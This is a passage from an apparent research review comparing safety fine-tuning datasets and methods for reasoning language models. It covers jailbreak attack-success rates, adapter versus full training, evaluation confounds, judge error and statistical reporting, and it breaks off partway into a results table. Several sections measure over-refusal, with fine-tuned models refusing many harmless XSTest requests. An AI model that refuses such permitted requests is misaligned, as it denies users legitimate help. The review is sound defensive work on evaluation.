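D_old is the old task's intrinsic dimension, meaning the stable rank of its matrix. A skill spread evenly over many directions has a high intrinsic dimension and loses little when the adapter erases one of them. If D_old is 118.5, one of the values in the paper's simulations, four surplus ranks could add an error of at most 3.4% of C. If D_old is 1.2, one surplus rank could add up to 83% of C.

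Low rank also limits what the adapter can learn. The error on the new task is at least C × (1 − r/D_new) when this is positive, where r is the adapter's rank and D_new is the new task's intrinsic dimension. If D_new were 10, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 90% of the error. Adapters should therefore work best when the new skill is narrow and the old one is broad. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that refusal is narrow and reasoning is broad, but they infer this from earlier work on refusal and from the complexity of reasoning, without measuring either dimension in a real model.

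The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. The two tasks must use input directions with no overlap, and the noise in each must be much weaker than the other's signal. The new task's signal must be strong enough for the adapter to learn it before it starts erasing the old one. The model has no successive layers or nonlinear steps. The result for full training applies only once the model has stopped changing. When the noise is weak, erasure is slow, so stopping early would leave much of the old task intact even under full training. Real safety fine-tuning lasts a few passes through the data, so the theorem is a doubtful explanation of the safety tax.

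### Adapters on ordinary chat models

The October 2025 study by Mou and colleagues tested jailbreaks, but on chat models without reasoning training. They trained the models on about 4,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses written by GPT-4. Then, using Llama-Guard-2 as the judge, they measured attack success on WildJailbreak and on SG-Bench, which applies six jailbreak techniques to harmful requests.

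| Chat model | Training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, SG-Bench | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 36.63% | 71.2% |
| | All weights | 0.05% | 0.08% | 60.4% |
| | Adapter | 7.80% | 0.85% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30% | 10.82% | 45.8% |
| | All weights | 0.05% | 0.01% | 32.6% |
| | Adapter | 0.45% | 0.07% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70% | 60.55% | 10.0% |
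| | All weights | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| | Adapter | 7.15% | 0.06% | 12.6% |

The adapters cut attack success to below 1% on SG-Bench and to between 0.45% and 7.80% on WildJailbreak, with little loss in mathematics. Full training blocked more attacks but harmed the models' other abilities far more. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, well below what guessing would score. Models trained this way also often refused harmless instructions. Adding 12,000 ordinary examples to full training restored some of the lost ability, but more attacks succeeded.

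Mou and colleagues call the test attacks unseen because the prompts come from other benchmarks, but the models had already been trained on many disguised requests, covering 15 types of jailbreak. DirectRefusal doesn't train models on such requests. Full training on the same prompts blocked at least as many attacks as the adapters did, so the protection probably came from the data, while the adapters helped preserve the models' other abilities.

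The researchers attribute this preservation to the low overlap between the adapter's update and the original weights. For each weight matrix, they compared the eight strongest input directions of the update with the eight strongest of the original matrix. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, the highest similarity was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full training. In most layers the adapters made larger changes than full training, so smaller updates can't explain why they did less damage. Low similarity is expected by chance, though, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of about 0.016. The more informative result may be that full training changes the directions the model already uses most.

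Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025) looked for safety-specific directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They identified the strongest directions in the weight changes produced by alignment or safety training. They then fine-tuned the safer models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new update that lay along those directions. Updates restricted this way improved mathematics more, and increased harmfulness more, than updates restricted to random directions. When they instead trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples and removed the same directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together.

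These results don't directly contradict those of Mou and colleagues, because an update can avoid the strongest directions in the original weights and still affect useful behaviour. But they are evidence against the idea that safety occupies a separate space that an adapter can change without affecting anything else. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that adapter updates overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full-training updates did. When they reduced the overlap further, the gains were modest and varied between benchmarks. If overlap were the main cause of lost reasoning, reducing it should have produced a clearer improvement.

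### The conflicting result on a small chat model

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried an adapter on a chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, but it did not balance safety and usefulness well. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and has a lower intrinsic dimension, so excess rank damages it more.

This failure is hard to reconcile with the theorem or with Mou and colleagues' success on four chat models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank 1 by default, which leaves no surplus rank. In that case, the linear model predicts almost no damage to the old skill, whatever the skill's dimension. Unless they used a higher rank for this experiment, something outside the linear model must explain the failure.

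Model size is one possible explanation, since the chat models in the other study had 7 to 14 billion parameters. A small model has narrower matrices and perhaps fewer spare directions. Results from Lee and colleagues support this only in part. A DirectRefusal adapter did not reduce harmful responses on StrongREJECT from the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model (82.1% before and 82.8% after), even though it is a reasoning model. But the same training cut the rate for the similarly sized Qwen3-1.7B from 36.1% to 5.8% with little loss of reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B was much safer before this training, so earlier safety training may matter as well as size.

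The two studies also trained and tested their chat models differently. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used five times the learning rate that Mou and colleagues used for adapters, which could do more harm to a small model. They measured usefulness on three short language-understanding tests, whereas Mou and colleagues used conversation, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. A fairer test would be to train adapters on the chat and reasoning versions of one model, with the same data and settings. Llama-3.1-8B would be a good choice because it has both chat and R1-Distill versions.

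## What a controlled comparison must hold fixed

Published results for the same dataset and model can differ widely. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model refused 36.4% of harmless XSTest requests after training on STAR-1, while Lee and colleagues reported 2.4%. For SafePath, the two teams reported 41.2% and 0%, respectively. Gaps this large must come from how the teams trained or tested the models.

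### What can differ besides the dataset

| What differs | How it can bias the comparison |
|---|---|
| Base model | A dataset looks better on a model that responds readily to safety training |
| Adapter or full training | Full training tends to strengthen refusals and damage reasoning more |
| Learning rate | A low rate makes a dataset look weak but harmless; a high rate makes it look safe but costly |
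| Epochs (passes through the data) | More passes strengthen both the benefits and the side effects |
| Number of examples | At equal epochs, a larger dataset gets more training |
| Decoding settings | Settings that suit one trained model can make another ramble or repeat itself |
| Response length limit | A short limit favours models that write short traces |
| Judge | A judge that also filtered the training data can favour that dataset |
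| Test prompts | Prompts from a dataset's own source favour that dataset |

The choice of base model alone can change how effective a dataset appears. Lee and colleagues used the same adapter settings for every model, yet fine-tuning on STAR-1 cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 54.0% to 3.5% in the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and only from 63.6% to 47.9% in the 7-billion-parameter one.

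Decoding settings and length limits affect a model's scores even before safety training. In and colleagues always took the most probable next token and allowed 6,000 tokens for MATH-500 and 8,000 for AIME. Lee and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem, each up to 32,768 tokens long. Before safety training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.4% on MATH-500 in the first setup and 87.4% in the second. On AIME, it scored 23.3% and 47.5%, respectively. A tight length limit could also make safety training appear to improve reasoning, if the trained model writes shorter traces and finishes more often.

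A short token limit can raise or lower the harmful-response rate on safety tests. Cutting off the reasoning trace can raise it if the missing part would have identified the problem, while cutting off the answer can lower it. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, fixed the thinking at 500 tokens, while In and colleagues allowed 1,024.

Judges differ in what they count as harmful. Yong and Bach scored answers from 1 to 5 and set the threshold for harm at 2, whereas Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe in their main safety tests, so an answer that scores 3 is harmful only by the first standard. Results from In and colleagues show that differences in judging can change which dataset looks safer. When Llama-3.1-8B judged whether models complied with harmful requests, R1-ACT looked safer than STAR-1 at 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. When GPT-4o judged whether the responses were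 safe, the order reversed at all three sizes.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the filter that selected the training data. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the data for their method, ThinkSafe, and to judge the trained models. They checked for bias by filtering with WildGuard instead, and the results barely changed. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety rules, avoids this problem by using separate models for evaluation.

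### Equal examples or equal steps

A training step is one update to the weights, calculated from a batch of examples. The number of steps is roughly

steps = examples × epochs / batch size.

Training on two datasets for the same number of epochs means more steps on the larger one. Matching the number of steps instead repeats each example in the smaller dataset more often, and the model may start to memorise those examples.

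Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (May 2026), which compares their method, SInternal, with STAR-1 and SafeChain. SInternal trains a model to judge whether its own answers are safe. Because STAR-1 is small, they trained on it for four epochs instead of two. With a batch size of 64, this gives the following amounts of training:

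| Training data | Examples | Epochs | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 with its harmless examples | 1,915 | 4 | 120 |
| SInternal | About 6,000 | 2 | 190 |
| SafeChain, plain requests only | About 20,000 | 2 | 625 |

Doubling the epochs for STAR-1 closed only a small part of the gap in training steps. Matching SafeChain's step count would have taken about 21 epochs, and the model would still have trained on less text, because SafeChain's examples are about three times as long.

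The imbalance in training steps doesn't undermine STAR-1's lead over SafeChain, because SafeChain had five times as many steps. The 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 2.9% of StrongREJECT requests after training on STAR-1 and 48.9% after training on SafeChain. SInternal's lead over STAR-1 is less certain because SInternal had over 50% more steps. On WildJailbreak, the harmful-response rate was 21.6% with SInternal and 30.0% with STAR-1.

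In their main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained SafePath on 400 requests, far fewer than ThinkSafe used, so they also trained it on ThinkSafe's full set of requests. For Qwen3-8B, the average of the harmful-response rates on three benchmarks and the over-refusal rate was 20.7% for the original SafePath, 11.5% for the version trained on the full set and 4.5% for ThinkSafe. Training SafePath on the same requests as ThinkSafe therefore removed more than half of the original gap.

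More data doesn't always help, though. In and colleagues compared 1,000 SafeChain examples with the full 40,000 on the 7-billion-parameter model. Compliance with harmful requests was almost the same (70.6% and 70.0%), but average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.1% with the small set to 62.0% with the full one.

The stopping point matters too, which is a reason to test after every epoch, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did.

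### Three ways to design the comparison

A team can train on every dataset with the same recipe, meaning the same type of training, learning rate, batch size and number of steps or epochs. This shows which dataset works best under that recipe, but another recipe might produce a different ranking. If the team tuned the recipe for its own dataset, that dataset also has an advantage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, for example, trained on SafeChain with the same settings they used for SInternal. Trying the same few learning rates on every dataset would reduce this advantage.

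Training on each dataset with its original recipe is better for choosing between complete methods, since nobody has to use a dataset with settings that don't suit it. But any difference in results could then come from the recipe rather than the dataset.

Lee and colleagues say their baselines follow the original settings. They kept the original number of epochs but used rank-32 adapters and batches of eight throughout. Wang and colleagues had trained all the weights on STAR-1 in batches of 128, which took about 40 steps, compared with 625 in Lee and colleagues' version. Lee and colleagues also list WildJailbreak as the source of their DirectRefusal examples, whereas Huang and colleagues had used BeaverTails. Because Lee and colleagues didn't reproduce the published methods, their study is best read as a test of how the datasets perform with one kind of adapter.

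Researchers can test whether the responses in a dataset matter by changing them while keeping the requests fixed. Jiang and colleagues replaced SafeChain's responses with GPT-3.5's answers to the same 40,000 requests, and Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning traces from ThinkSafe's refusals. These comparisons isolate the effect of the responses, but they can't rank the published datasets, which also use different requests.

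Filtering can undermine this design by changing which requests remain in the dataset. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues applied SafeChain's filter, which requires five safe responses, to answers that the student wrote without any instruction to refuse. A request that the student handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing (0.5⁵), compared with 59% for one that it handles safely 90% of the time. The filtered set therefore contains easier requests as well as different responses. Keeping only the requests that pass the filter in every version avoids this problem.

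### STAR-1 and SafePath on the same model

At least five teams have tested STAR-1 on the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Each pair of figures in the table gives the rates before and after safety training. Where a team reported compliance with harmless requests, the refusal figure is 100% minus the compliance rate.

| Team | Training on STAR-1 | Harmful responses, StrongREJECT | Refusals, harmless XSTest |
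|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | All weights, about 40 steps, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 63.9% → 1.0% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Adapters on two attention matrices per layer, 625 steps, 10⁻⁵ | 63.6% → 47.9% | 1.2% → 2.4% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Adapters on all modules, about 120 steps, 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 50.2% → 2.9% | 9.2% → 22.8% |
| In and colleagues | Not given with the results | 74.4% → 6.7% | 0.4% → 33.2% |
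| Fu and colleagues | Not given with the results | – | 1.6% → 36.4% |

The rates measured before safety training help separate the effects of testing from those of training. All the studies started with the same model, so any difference between these rates must come from the tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 9.2% probably reflects a stricter count, since they credited only full compliance and treated partial refusals as failures. The starting rates of Lee and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, by contrast, differ by just one request in 250. Different judges are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2.4% and 36.4%, though they could still differ on hedged answers that appear only after safety training.

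A likelier explanation is that the training had much less effect in Lee and colleagues' study. After STAR-1 training, their model still gave harmful responses to almost half of the StrongREJECT requests, and with SafePath the rate rose slightly, from 63.6% to 64.9%. In Fu and colleagues' study, both methods cut harmful responses to plainly stated requests from 28% to 0%. A model that has barely learned to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to refuse many harmless ones, so Lee and colleagues' figures of 2.4% and 0% are weak evidence that these methods avoid over-refusal.

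Adapters alone can't account for the weak effect, because Zhang, Chen and colleagues also used them and harmful responses fell to 2.9%. But their adapters covered every module, with a learning rate 20 times higher than Lee and colleagues' and a scaling factor, α/r, of 2 instead of 0.5. Lee and colleagues' adapters probably changed the 7-billion-parameter model too little, despite five times as many steps. This doesn't explain why the same settings worked well on the 8-billion-parameter model, where over-refusal also rose from 0.4% to 12.0%.

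Similar questions remain about SafePath. Jeung and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and cut harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 49.2% to 10.4%. Lee and colleagues saw no improvement, but their settings imply about 200 steps, so too few steps can't explain their result.

Fu and colleagues don't report with their results where the trained weights came from or which judge they used for XSTest. They may have downloaded models released by the original teams, which would fit the strong effect on harmful requests. It's also unclear whether their STAR-1 model was trained on the 915 harmless examples, which should reduce over-refusal. Running both sets of weights through both teams' tests would show how much of the gap comes from training.

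### Overlap between training and test prompts

A fine-tuning dataset can look better than it would on unfamiliar requests if some of its prompts also appear in the test set or come from the same source as the test prompts.

WildJailbreak is the main example, since SafeChain, SafePath, R1-ACT and ThinkSafe all draw on its training set and most of the studies also test on it. Its training and test prompts are separate but can share a style, so a model may score well partly because it has learned to recognise that style.

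STAR-1 may overlap with HarmBench, which Lee and colleagues later used to test it. Wang and colleagues included HarmBench in their original pool of requests. They removed requests that resembled their own test questions, but HarmBench wasn't one of their tests, so its requests may have remained. If the overlap gave STAR-1 an advantage, it wasn't obvious, because on the 8-billion-parameter model STAR-1 cut harmful responses from 52.3% to 21.3% on HarmBench, a much smaller improvement than on StrongREJECT.

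Training on data from the same source as a benchmark doesn't guarantee a good score on it either. SafePath trained on WildJailbreak requests, yet in Lee and colleagues' study it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak only from 53.2% to 52.7%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues dealt with overlap by removing the disguised requests from SafeChain. This made WildJailbreak a better test of unfamiliar attacks, but they were no longer testing SafeChain as published. SInternal's training requests included 2,000 from WildJailbreak as well as all of STAR-1's, which may have helped it beat STAR-1 on WildJailbreak. But SInternal also did better on Fortress, a benchmark from another source, with 22.6% harmful responses compared with STAR-1's 33.2%, so familiarity with WildJailbreak can't fully explain its advantage.

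### A protocol for a small team

A small team could compare DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. In and colleagues took 90 minutes to train on 1,000 short examples for 15 epochs. By extrapolation, training for the comparison should take less than 100 hours on one graphics card. Generating the test responses may well take longer than the training.

1. Use the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill models, since a recipe that works on one can fail on the other.
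2. Take 900 harmful examples from each dataset and remove any that closely resemble the test prompts, replacing them from the same dataset where possible. Cut all four sets to the same size, then add the same 100 harmless requests to each, with answers written by the base model.
3. Train rank-16 adapters on all modules for five epochs in batches of 16, which gives about 315 steps. Try learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for every dataset. Choose between them on separate validation prompts, using a rule fixed in advance, and repeat the chosen run with two more random seeds.
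4. Train on SafeChain again for 315 steps, this time using about 5,000 different examples once each. This shows whether variety helps when the number of steps stays the same.
5. In a separate experiment, give one set of harmful requests three kinds of response: a fixed refusal, an unguided teacher trace and a trace based on a written policy. Keep only the requests that have an acceptable response of every kind.
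6. Test the base and trained models with the same code on StrongREJECT, XSTest, MATH-500, GPQA and a jailbreak benchmark unrelated to any of the training sources. Use the developer's recommended sampling settings, allow 32,768 tokens, and count unfinished responses separately.
7. Use two safety judges that had no role in making the datasets. This rules out Llama-Guard, which filtered SafeChain, and GPT-4o, which helped to make STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Check a sample of their disagreements by hand.
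8. Report every run next to the base model's results, with a measure of uncertainty, and release the adapters and test responses so that other teams can judge them again.

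## How to report gains and losses against the base model

Relative and percentage-point reductions can both be accurate yet give opposite impressions of where a dataset helped more. In tests by Lee and colleagues, STAR-1 cut Qwen3-8B's harmful responses by 71% on StrongREJECT and 30% on HarmBench, but in percentage points the reductions were 3.2 and 10.6, respectively.

### Percentage points and relative change

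For any rate,

change = rate after fine-tuning − rate of the base model

relative change = change / rate of the base model.

The first way to report a change from the base model is in percentage points. A negative change is an improvement for harmful responses and over-refusal, while a positive change is an improvement for reasoning accuracy. Defence rates have to be subtracted from 100% first, so that a negative change is an improvement for them too.

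| Benchmark | Base Qwen3-8B | After STAR-1 | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 4.47% | 1.28% | −3.19 points | −3.19 / 4.47 = −71% |
| HarmBench | 35.05% | 24.42% | −10.63 points | −10.63 / 35.05 = −30% |

The base model gave harmful responses to only 4.5% of StrongREJECT requests, so no dataset could have lowered that rate by more than 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 removed most of these failures. On HarmBench, it prevented more harmful responses per hundred requests, but the fine-tuned model still failed on almost a quarter of the requests.

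Relative changes can mislead when the base rate is low. STAR-1's 71% reduction in harmful responses on StrongREJECT was a fall from 14 to 4 out of 313, or 3.2 percentage points, whereas SafePath's 83.3% reduction in attack success was a fall of 43.8 points. The relative change also depends on which rate a paper uses. Reported as a defence rate, the same STAR-1 result is a rise from 95.53% to 98.72%, a relative gain of only 3.3%. The change in points is the same size for either rate, so it is safer to lead with points and always give the base rate.

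### How an average can reverse the verdict

Lee and colleagues' safety average combines three harmful-response rates with the over-refusal rate. Whether Qwen3-8B trained on DirectRefusal shows a gain or a loss against the base model depends on whether the average includes over-refusal.

| Measure | Base Qwen3-8B | After DirectRefusal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of three harmful-response rates | 26.0% | 18.1% | −7.8 points |
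| Over-refusal | 0.4% | 37.6% | +37.2 points |
| Average of all four rates | 19.6% | 23.0% | +3.4 points |

The model gave fewer harmful responses on all three benchmarks, yet its overall safety score got worse. The four-part average gives over-refusal a quarter of the weight, and in this case any weight above about 17% makes the overall score worse despite the drop in harmful responses. Leaving over-refusal out would hide a large difference between DirectRefusal and STAR-1. STAR-1's mean harmful-response rate on the same model was 18.3%, almost identical to DirectRefusal's, but its over-refusal rate was only 6.8%. Papers should report harmful responses and over-refusal separately, alongside any average.

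### Intervals and paired tests

Small tests give imprecise rates. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used a 50-request subset of WildJailbreak when they needed several responses to each request. If 6 of 50 responses are unsafe, the measured rate p is 12%, but the model's rate on a much larger set of similar requests could be quite different. A Wilson interval gives a plausible range. For n responses, its ends are

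[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 50, this is (0.158 ± 0.098) / 1.077, or about 6% to 24%. Even a model with no unsafe responses out of 50 could have a true rate of up to 7%.

Comparing two separate intervals is a poor way to judge a change, because the base and fine-tuned models respond to the same prompts. In the StrongREJECT example, the intervals are 2.7–7.4% before STAR-1 and 0.5–3.2% after it. Because these overlap, a reader might think the improvement could be due to chance.

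McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores prompts on which both models are safe or both are unsafe, and counts the prompts on which only the base model is unsafe (b) and those on which only the fine-tuned model is unsafe (c). If training made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The two-sided p-value is then

2 × Σⱼ C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), for j from 0 to the smaller of b and c,

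with a maximum of 1. C(b + c, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from b + c.

Lee and colleagues' tables give only totals, but these are enough to show that chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall in harmful StrongREJECT responses from 14 to 4. The number of prompts that changed from harmful to safe responses (b) must be 10 more than the number that changed the other way (c), and c can't exceed 4. The p-value therefore ranges from 0.002 if c is 0 to 0.031 if c is 4.

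Paired tests are useful for reasoning scores too. Latif and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train VibeThinker-3B to be safer, and the number of mathematics problems it solved fell from 186 to 176 out of 200. An unpaired test gave p = 0.088, while a paired test, based on the 22 problems that only one version of the model solved, gave p = 0.052. Neither is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the paired test provides stronger evidence of a loss.

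### Repeated responses and training seeds

These tests treat each response as fixed, but the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. Latif and colleagues tested the same saved models twice on 200 harmful prompts, with the models always choosing the most probable next token. The model trained with GRPO looked 3.0 points less safe than the base model in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other. The likely cause was tiny rounding differences in the computation, which can change one token and therefore everything after it.

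When eight responses were then sampled for each prompt, the change with GRPO was −0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.6). The paper's own method, ESPG, tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score well. The change with ESPG was −5.5 points (interval −7.6 to −3.5).

More responses reduce only part of the uncertainty. If pᵢ is the chance of an unsafe response to prompt i, and the test samples K responses to each prompt, the variance of a prompt's average is

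Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K.

A larger K shrinks the second term but not the first, which comes from some prompts being harder than others. Eight responses to each of 200 prompts therefore can't count as 1,600 independent results. Latif and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of prompts, keeping all models' responses to each prompt together.

Researchers also need to explain how they combine repeated responses to the same request. When Jiang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on 60 StrongREJECT requests, 52.3% of responses were unsafe, but 81.7% of requests drew at least one unsafe response in five attempts. These two rates measure different things, so one can't serve as the baseline for the other. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates are comparable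 only if they are valid measurements of comparable quantities.

None of these intervals covers variation between training runs. Changing the random seed alters the order of the training examples and an adapter's starting weights, which can change the finished model. Latif and colleagues used one seed for each method, so their interval for ESPG applies only to that trained model. A claim about a dataset needs several seeds, with each result shown. Three is a bare minimum, since a 95% interval for the mean result then extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side.

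### Counting wins across benchmarks

A paper that tests many models on many benchmarks will find some improvements by chance. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Lee and colleagues' main comparison has seven models and eight benchmarks, which gives 56 comparisons with the base model for each dataset. With no real effects, about three of these would fall below p = 0.05 by chance.

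The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Latif and colleagues made six paired comparisons of answer safety, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0083. One result with p = 0.0090 no longer passes. The correction is strict, but it works only if researchers count every comparison they made, including those they didn't report.

Counting wins also ignores their size. On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 beat DirectRefusal on StrongREJECT by only two responses out of 313. A dataset with an even chance of winning each of eight benchmarks would still win six or more 14% of the time, and more often if the benchmarks overlap. It is better to choose one or two main measures before training and treat the rest as supporting evidence.

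### Traces, answers and missing answers

A reasoning model can write harmful instructions in its trace and then refuse in its answer. Latif and colleagues therefore report unsafe rates for the trace alone, the answer alone, either part when the two are judged separately, and the complete response judged as a whole. When Jiang and colleagues had Llama-Guard judge the traces and answers of R1 and its distilled models, the results depended heavily on which part was judged.

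| Measure | Unsafe, StrongREJECT | Unsafe, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Trace only | 57.2% | 44.6% |
| Answer only | 36.5% | 43.0% |
| Either part | 58.9% | 51.1% |

The models gave unsafe answers more often on WildJailbreak than on StrongREJECT. But they did worse on StrongREJECT when unsafe traces also counted as failures, as 22.4% of responses there had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. The answer-only rate is the most relevant if a company hides the trace. For an open-weight model, the rate that includes unsafe traces matters too.

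Judging the complete response at once is simpler but can miss harmful content. In Latif and colleagues' test of the original VibeThinker-3B, the judge labelled 41 of 1,600 complete responses safe even though it had labelled the answers in them unsafe. The judge also saw only the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters of long texts, so it could have missed harmful content in the middle.

Missing answers should not count as refusals. Most of VibeThinker-3B's missing answers came from traces that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. The model answered 63.8% of the prompts in the first test and 97.1% in a later test that switched to random sampling, so the missing answers had more to do with the decoding method than with safety.

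If a model answers a share c of the prompts and a share u of those answers are unsafe, the unsafe rate over all prompts lies between

c × u and c × u + (1 − c).

The lower limit assumes that every missing answer would have been safe, and the upper limit assumes that every one would have been unsafe. The range for VibeThinker-3B's first test is 11.7% to 47.9%. Safety training that makes a model ramble without finishing its answers could lower its apparent harmful-response rate without making it refuse more often. Papers should report c for both models and compare their answers on the prompts that both completed.

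### How judge errors shrink or create a difference

Suppose a judge correctly flags a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If the true harmful-response rate is θ, the measured rate is

m = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

When s and f are the same for both models, subtracting the base model's rate from the fine-tuned model's rate cancels the first f:

measured change = (s − f) × true change.

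*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures judge quality with the factor s − f, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and harmful responses at the same rate.

Judge errors can greatly shrink the measured improvement on jailbreaks. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an ensemble of evaluators, missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones, which gives s = 0.836, f = 0.379 and J = 0.457. If training cut the true rate of harmful responses from 40% to 20%, this judge would report a fall from 56.2% to 47.0%. The 20-point improvement would look like 9 points, and the 50% relative reduction would look like 16%. A perfectly safe model would still score 37.9%, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately.

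*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that reverses the formula:

estimated θ = (m − f) / (s − f).

Dividing by J also magnifies the uncertainty, by a factor of 2.2 in this example, and errors in s and f add to it. Researchers estimate s and f from responses that people have labelled, which may be easier to classify than those in the real test. Jiang and colleagues' pilot test of Llama-Guard, for example, left out 88 responses that the human labellers marked as unsure.

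If a judge's error rates differ between the base model and the fine-tuned model, the measured rate of harmful responses can change even when the true rate doesn't. Suppose 20% of responses are harmful both before and after training, and the judge catches 90% of them in both cases. It wrongly flags 10% of the base model's safe responses, which discuss the topic at length, but only 2% of the fine-tuned model's, which are brief refusals. The measured rate falls from 26.0% to 19.6%, although the model is no safer. This is a particular risk with safety datasets because they change how a model writes as well as whether it refuses.

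Latif and colleagues found signs of such errors when they gave the same responses to three judges. Claude Haiku labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%. In more than half of the disagreements they examined, Haiku alone had flagged the response, often because it contained a borderline explanation or discussed a harmful topic at length.

They report that the judges ranked models similarly overall, but in one of their examples the judges disagreed about whether training made the model safer. Haiku rated a version of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning 17 points less safe than the pretrained model, while the GPT model rated it 2 points safer and Opus rated it 7 points safer. A judge's errors can't reverse the direction of a change if its error rates are the same for both models and J is positive. Unless chance explains the disagreement, the judges' error rates must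 have differed between the two models, or the judges must have applied different definitions of harm.

Applying the same correction to both models can make the comparison less accurate. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, which had judges assess correctness rather than safety, one judge's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. It is safer to hand-label a random sample of responses from each model, without showing the labellers which model wrote them, and estimate s and f separately for each model.

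### A model results table

The table below applies these rules to Lee and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages and the number of prompts, and the ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. The table omits the relative change for XSTest because the base model refused only one harmless request. It omits the interval for MATH-500 because the scores average eight attempts at each problem, and those attempts aren't independent. A complete table would also show the share of prompts answered, a paired interval for each change, the judge's error rates and the result for each training seed.

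| Test | Model | Result | Change (points) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful responses | Base Qwen3-8B | 14/313 = 4.5% (2.7–7.4%) | – | – |
| | DirectRefusal | 6/313 = 1.9% (0.9–4.1%) | −2.6 | −57% |
| | STAR-1 | 4/313 = 1.3% (0.5–3.2%) | −3.2 | −71% |
| XSTest, harmless requests refused | Base Qwen3-8B | 1/250 = 0.4% (0.1–2.2%) | – | – |
| | DirectRefusal | 94/250 = 37.6% (31.8–43.7%) | +37.2 | – |
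| | STAR-1 | 17/250 = 6.8% (4.3–10.6%) | +6.4 | – |
| MATH-500, accuracy | Base Qwen3-8B | 94.2% | – | – |
| | DirectRefusal | 93.6% | −0.6 | −0.6% |
| | STAR-1 | 93.7% | −0.5 | −0.5% |

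## Results of six datasets and methods on seven models

Lee and colleagues made the broadest comparison under one set-up. They trained four Qwen3 models and three R1-Distill models with DirectRefusal, SafeChain, STAR-1, SafePath, SafeKey and ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe is their own method, so its lead deserves more scrutiny than the ranking of the other five.

ThinkSafe takes SafeChain's requests and has each model generate its own training responses, which may disturb the model less than training on a teacher model's text. For harmful requests, ThinkSafe adds an instruction to the prompt that the request is harmful and the model should refuse, but omits this instruction from the training examples. Llama-Guard-3 removes any response it labels unsafe.

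Every method trained rank-32 adapters on the query and value projections in each attention layer, but the number of training steps varied widely. With a batch size of eight, the listed dataset sizes and epochs imply about 15,000 steps for SafeChain and ThinkSafe, 625 for DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and SafeKey, and 200 for SafePath. ThinkSafe and SafeChain are the best-matched pair because they used the same requests and nearly the same number of steps. The safety tests sampled one response per request, and the results include no measure of variation between training runs, so small differences mean little.

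### Harmful responses

The table below shows harmful-response rates averaged across HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. The base column gives the rate before safety training, and the other columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Base | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
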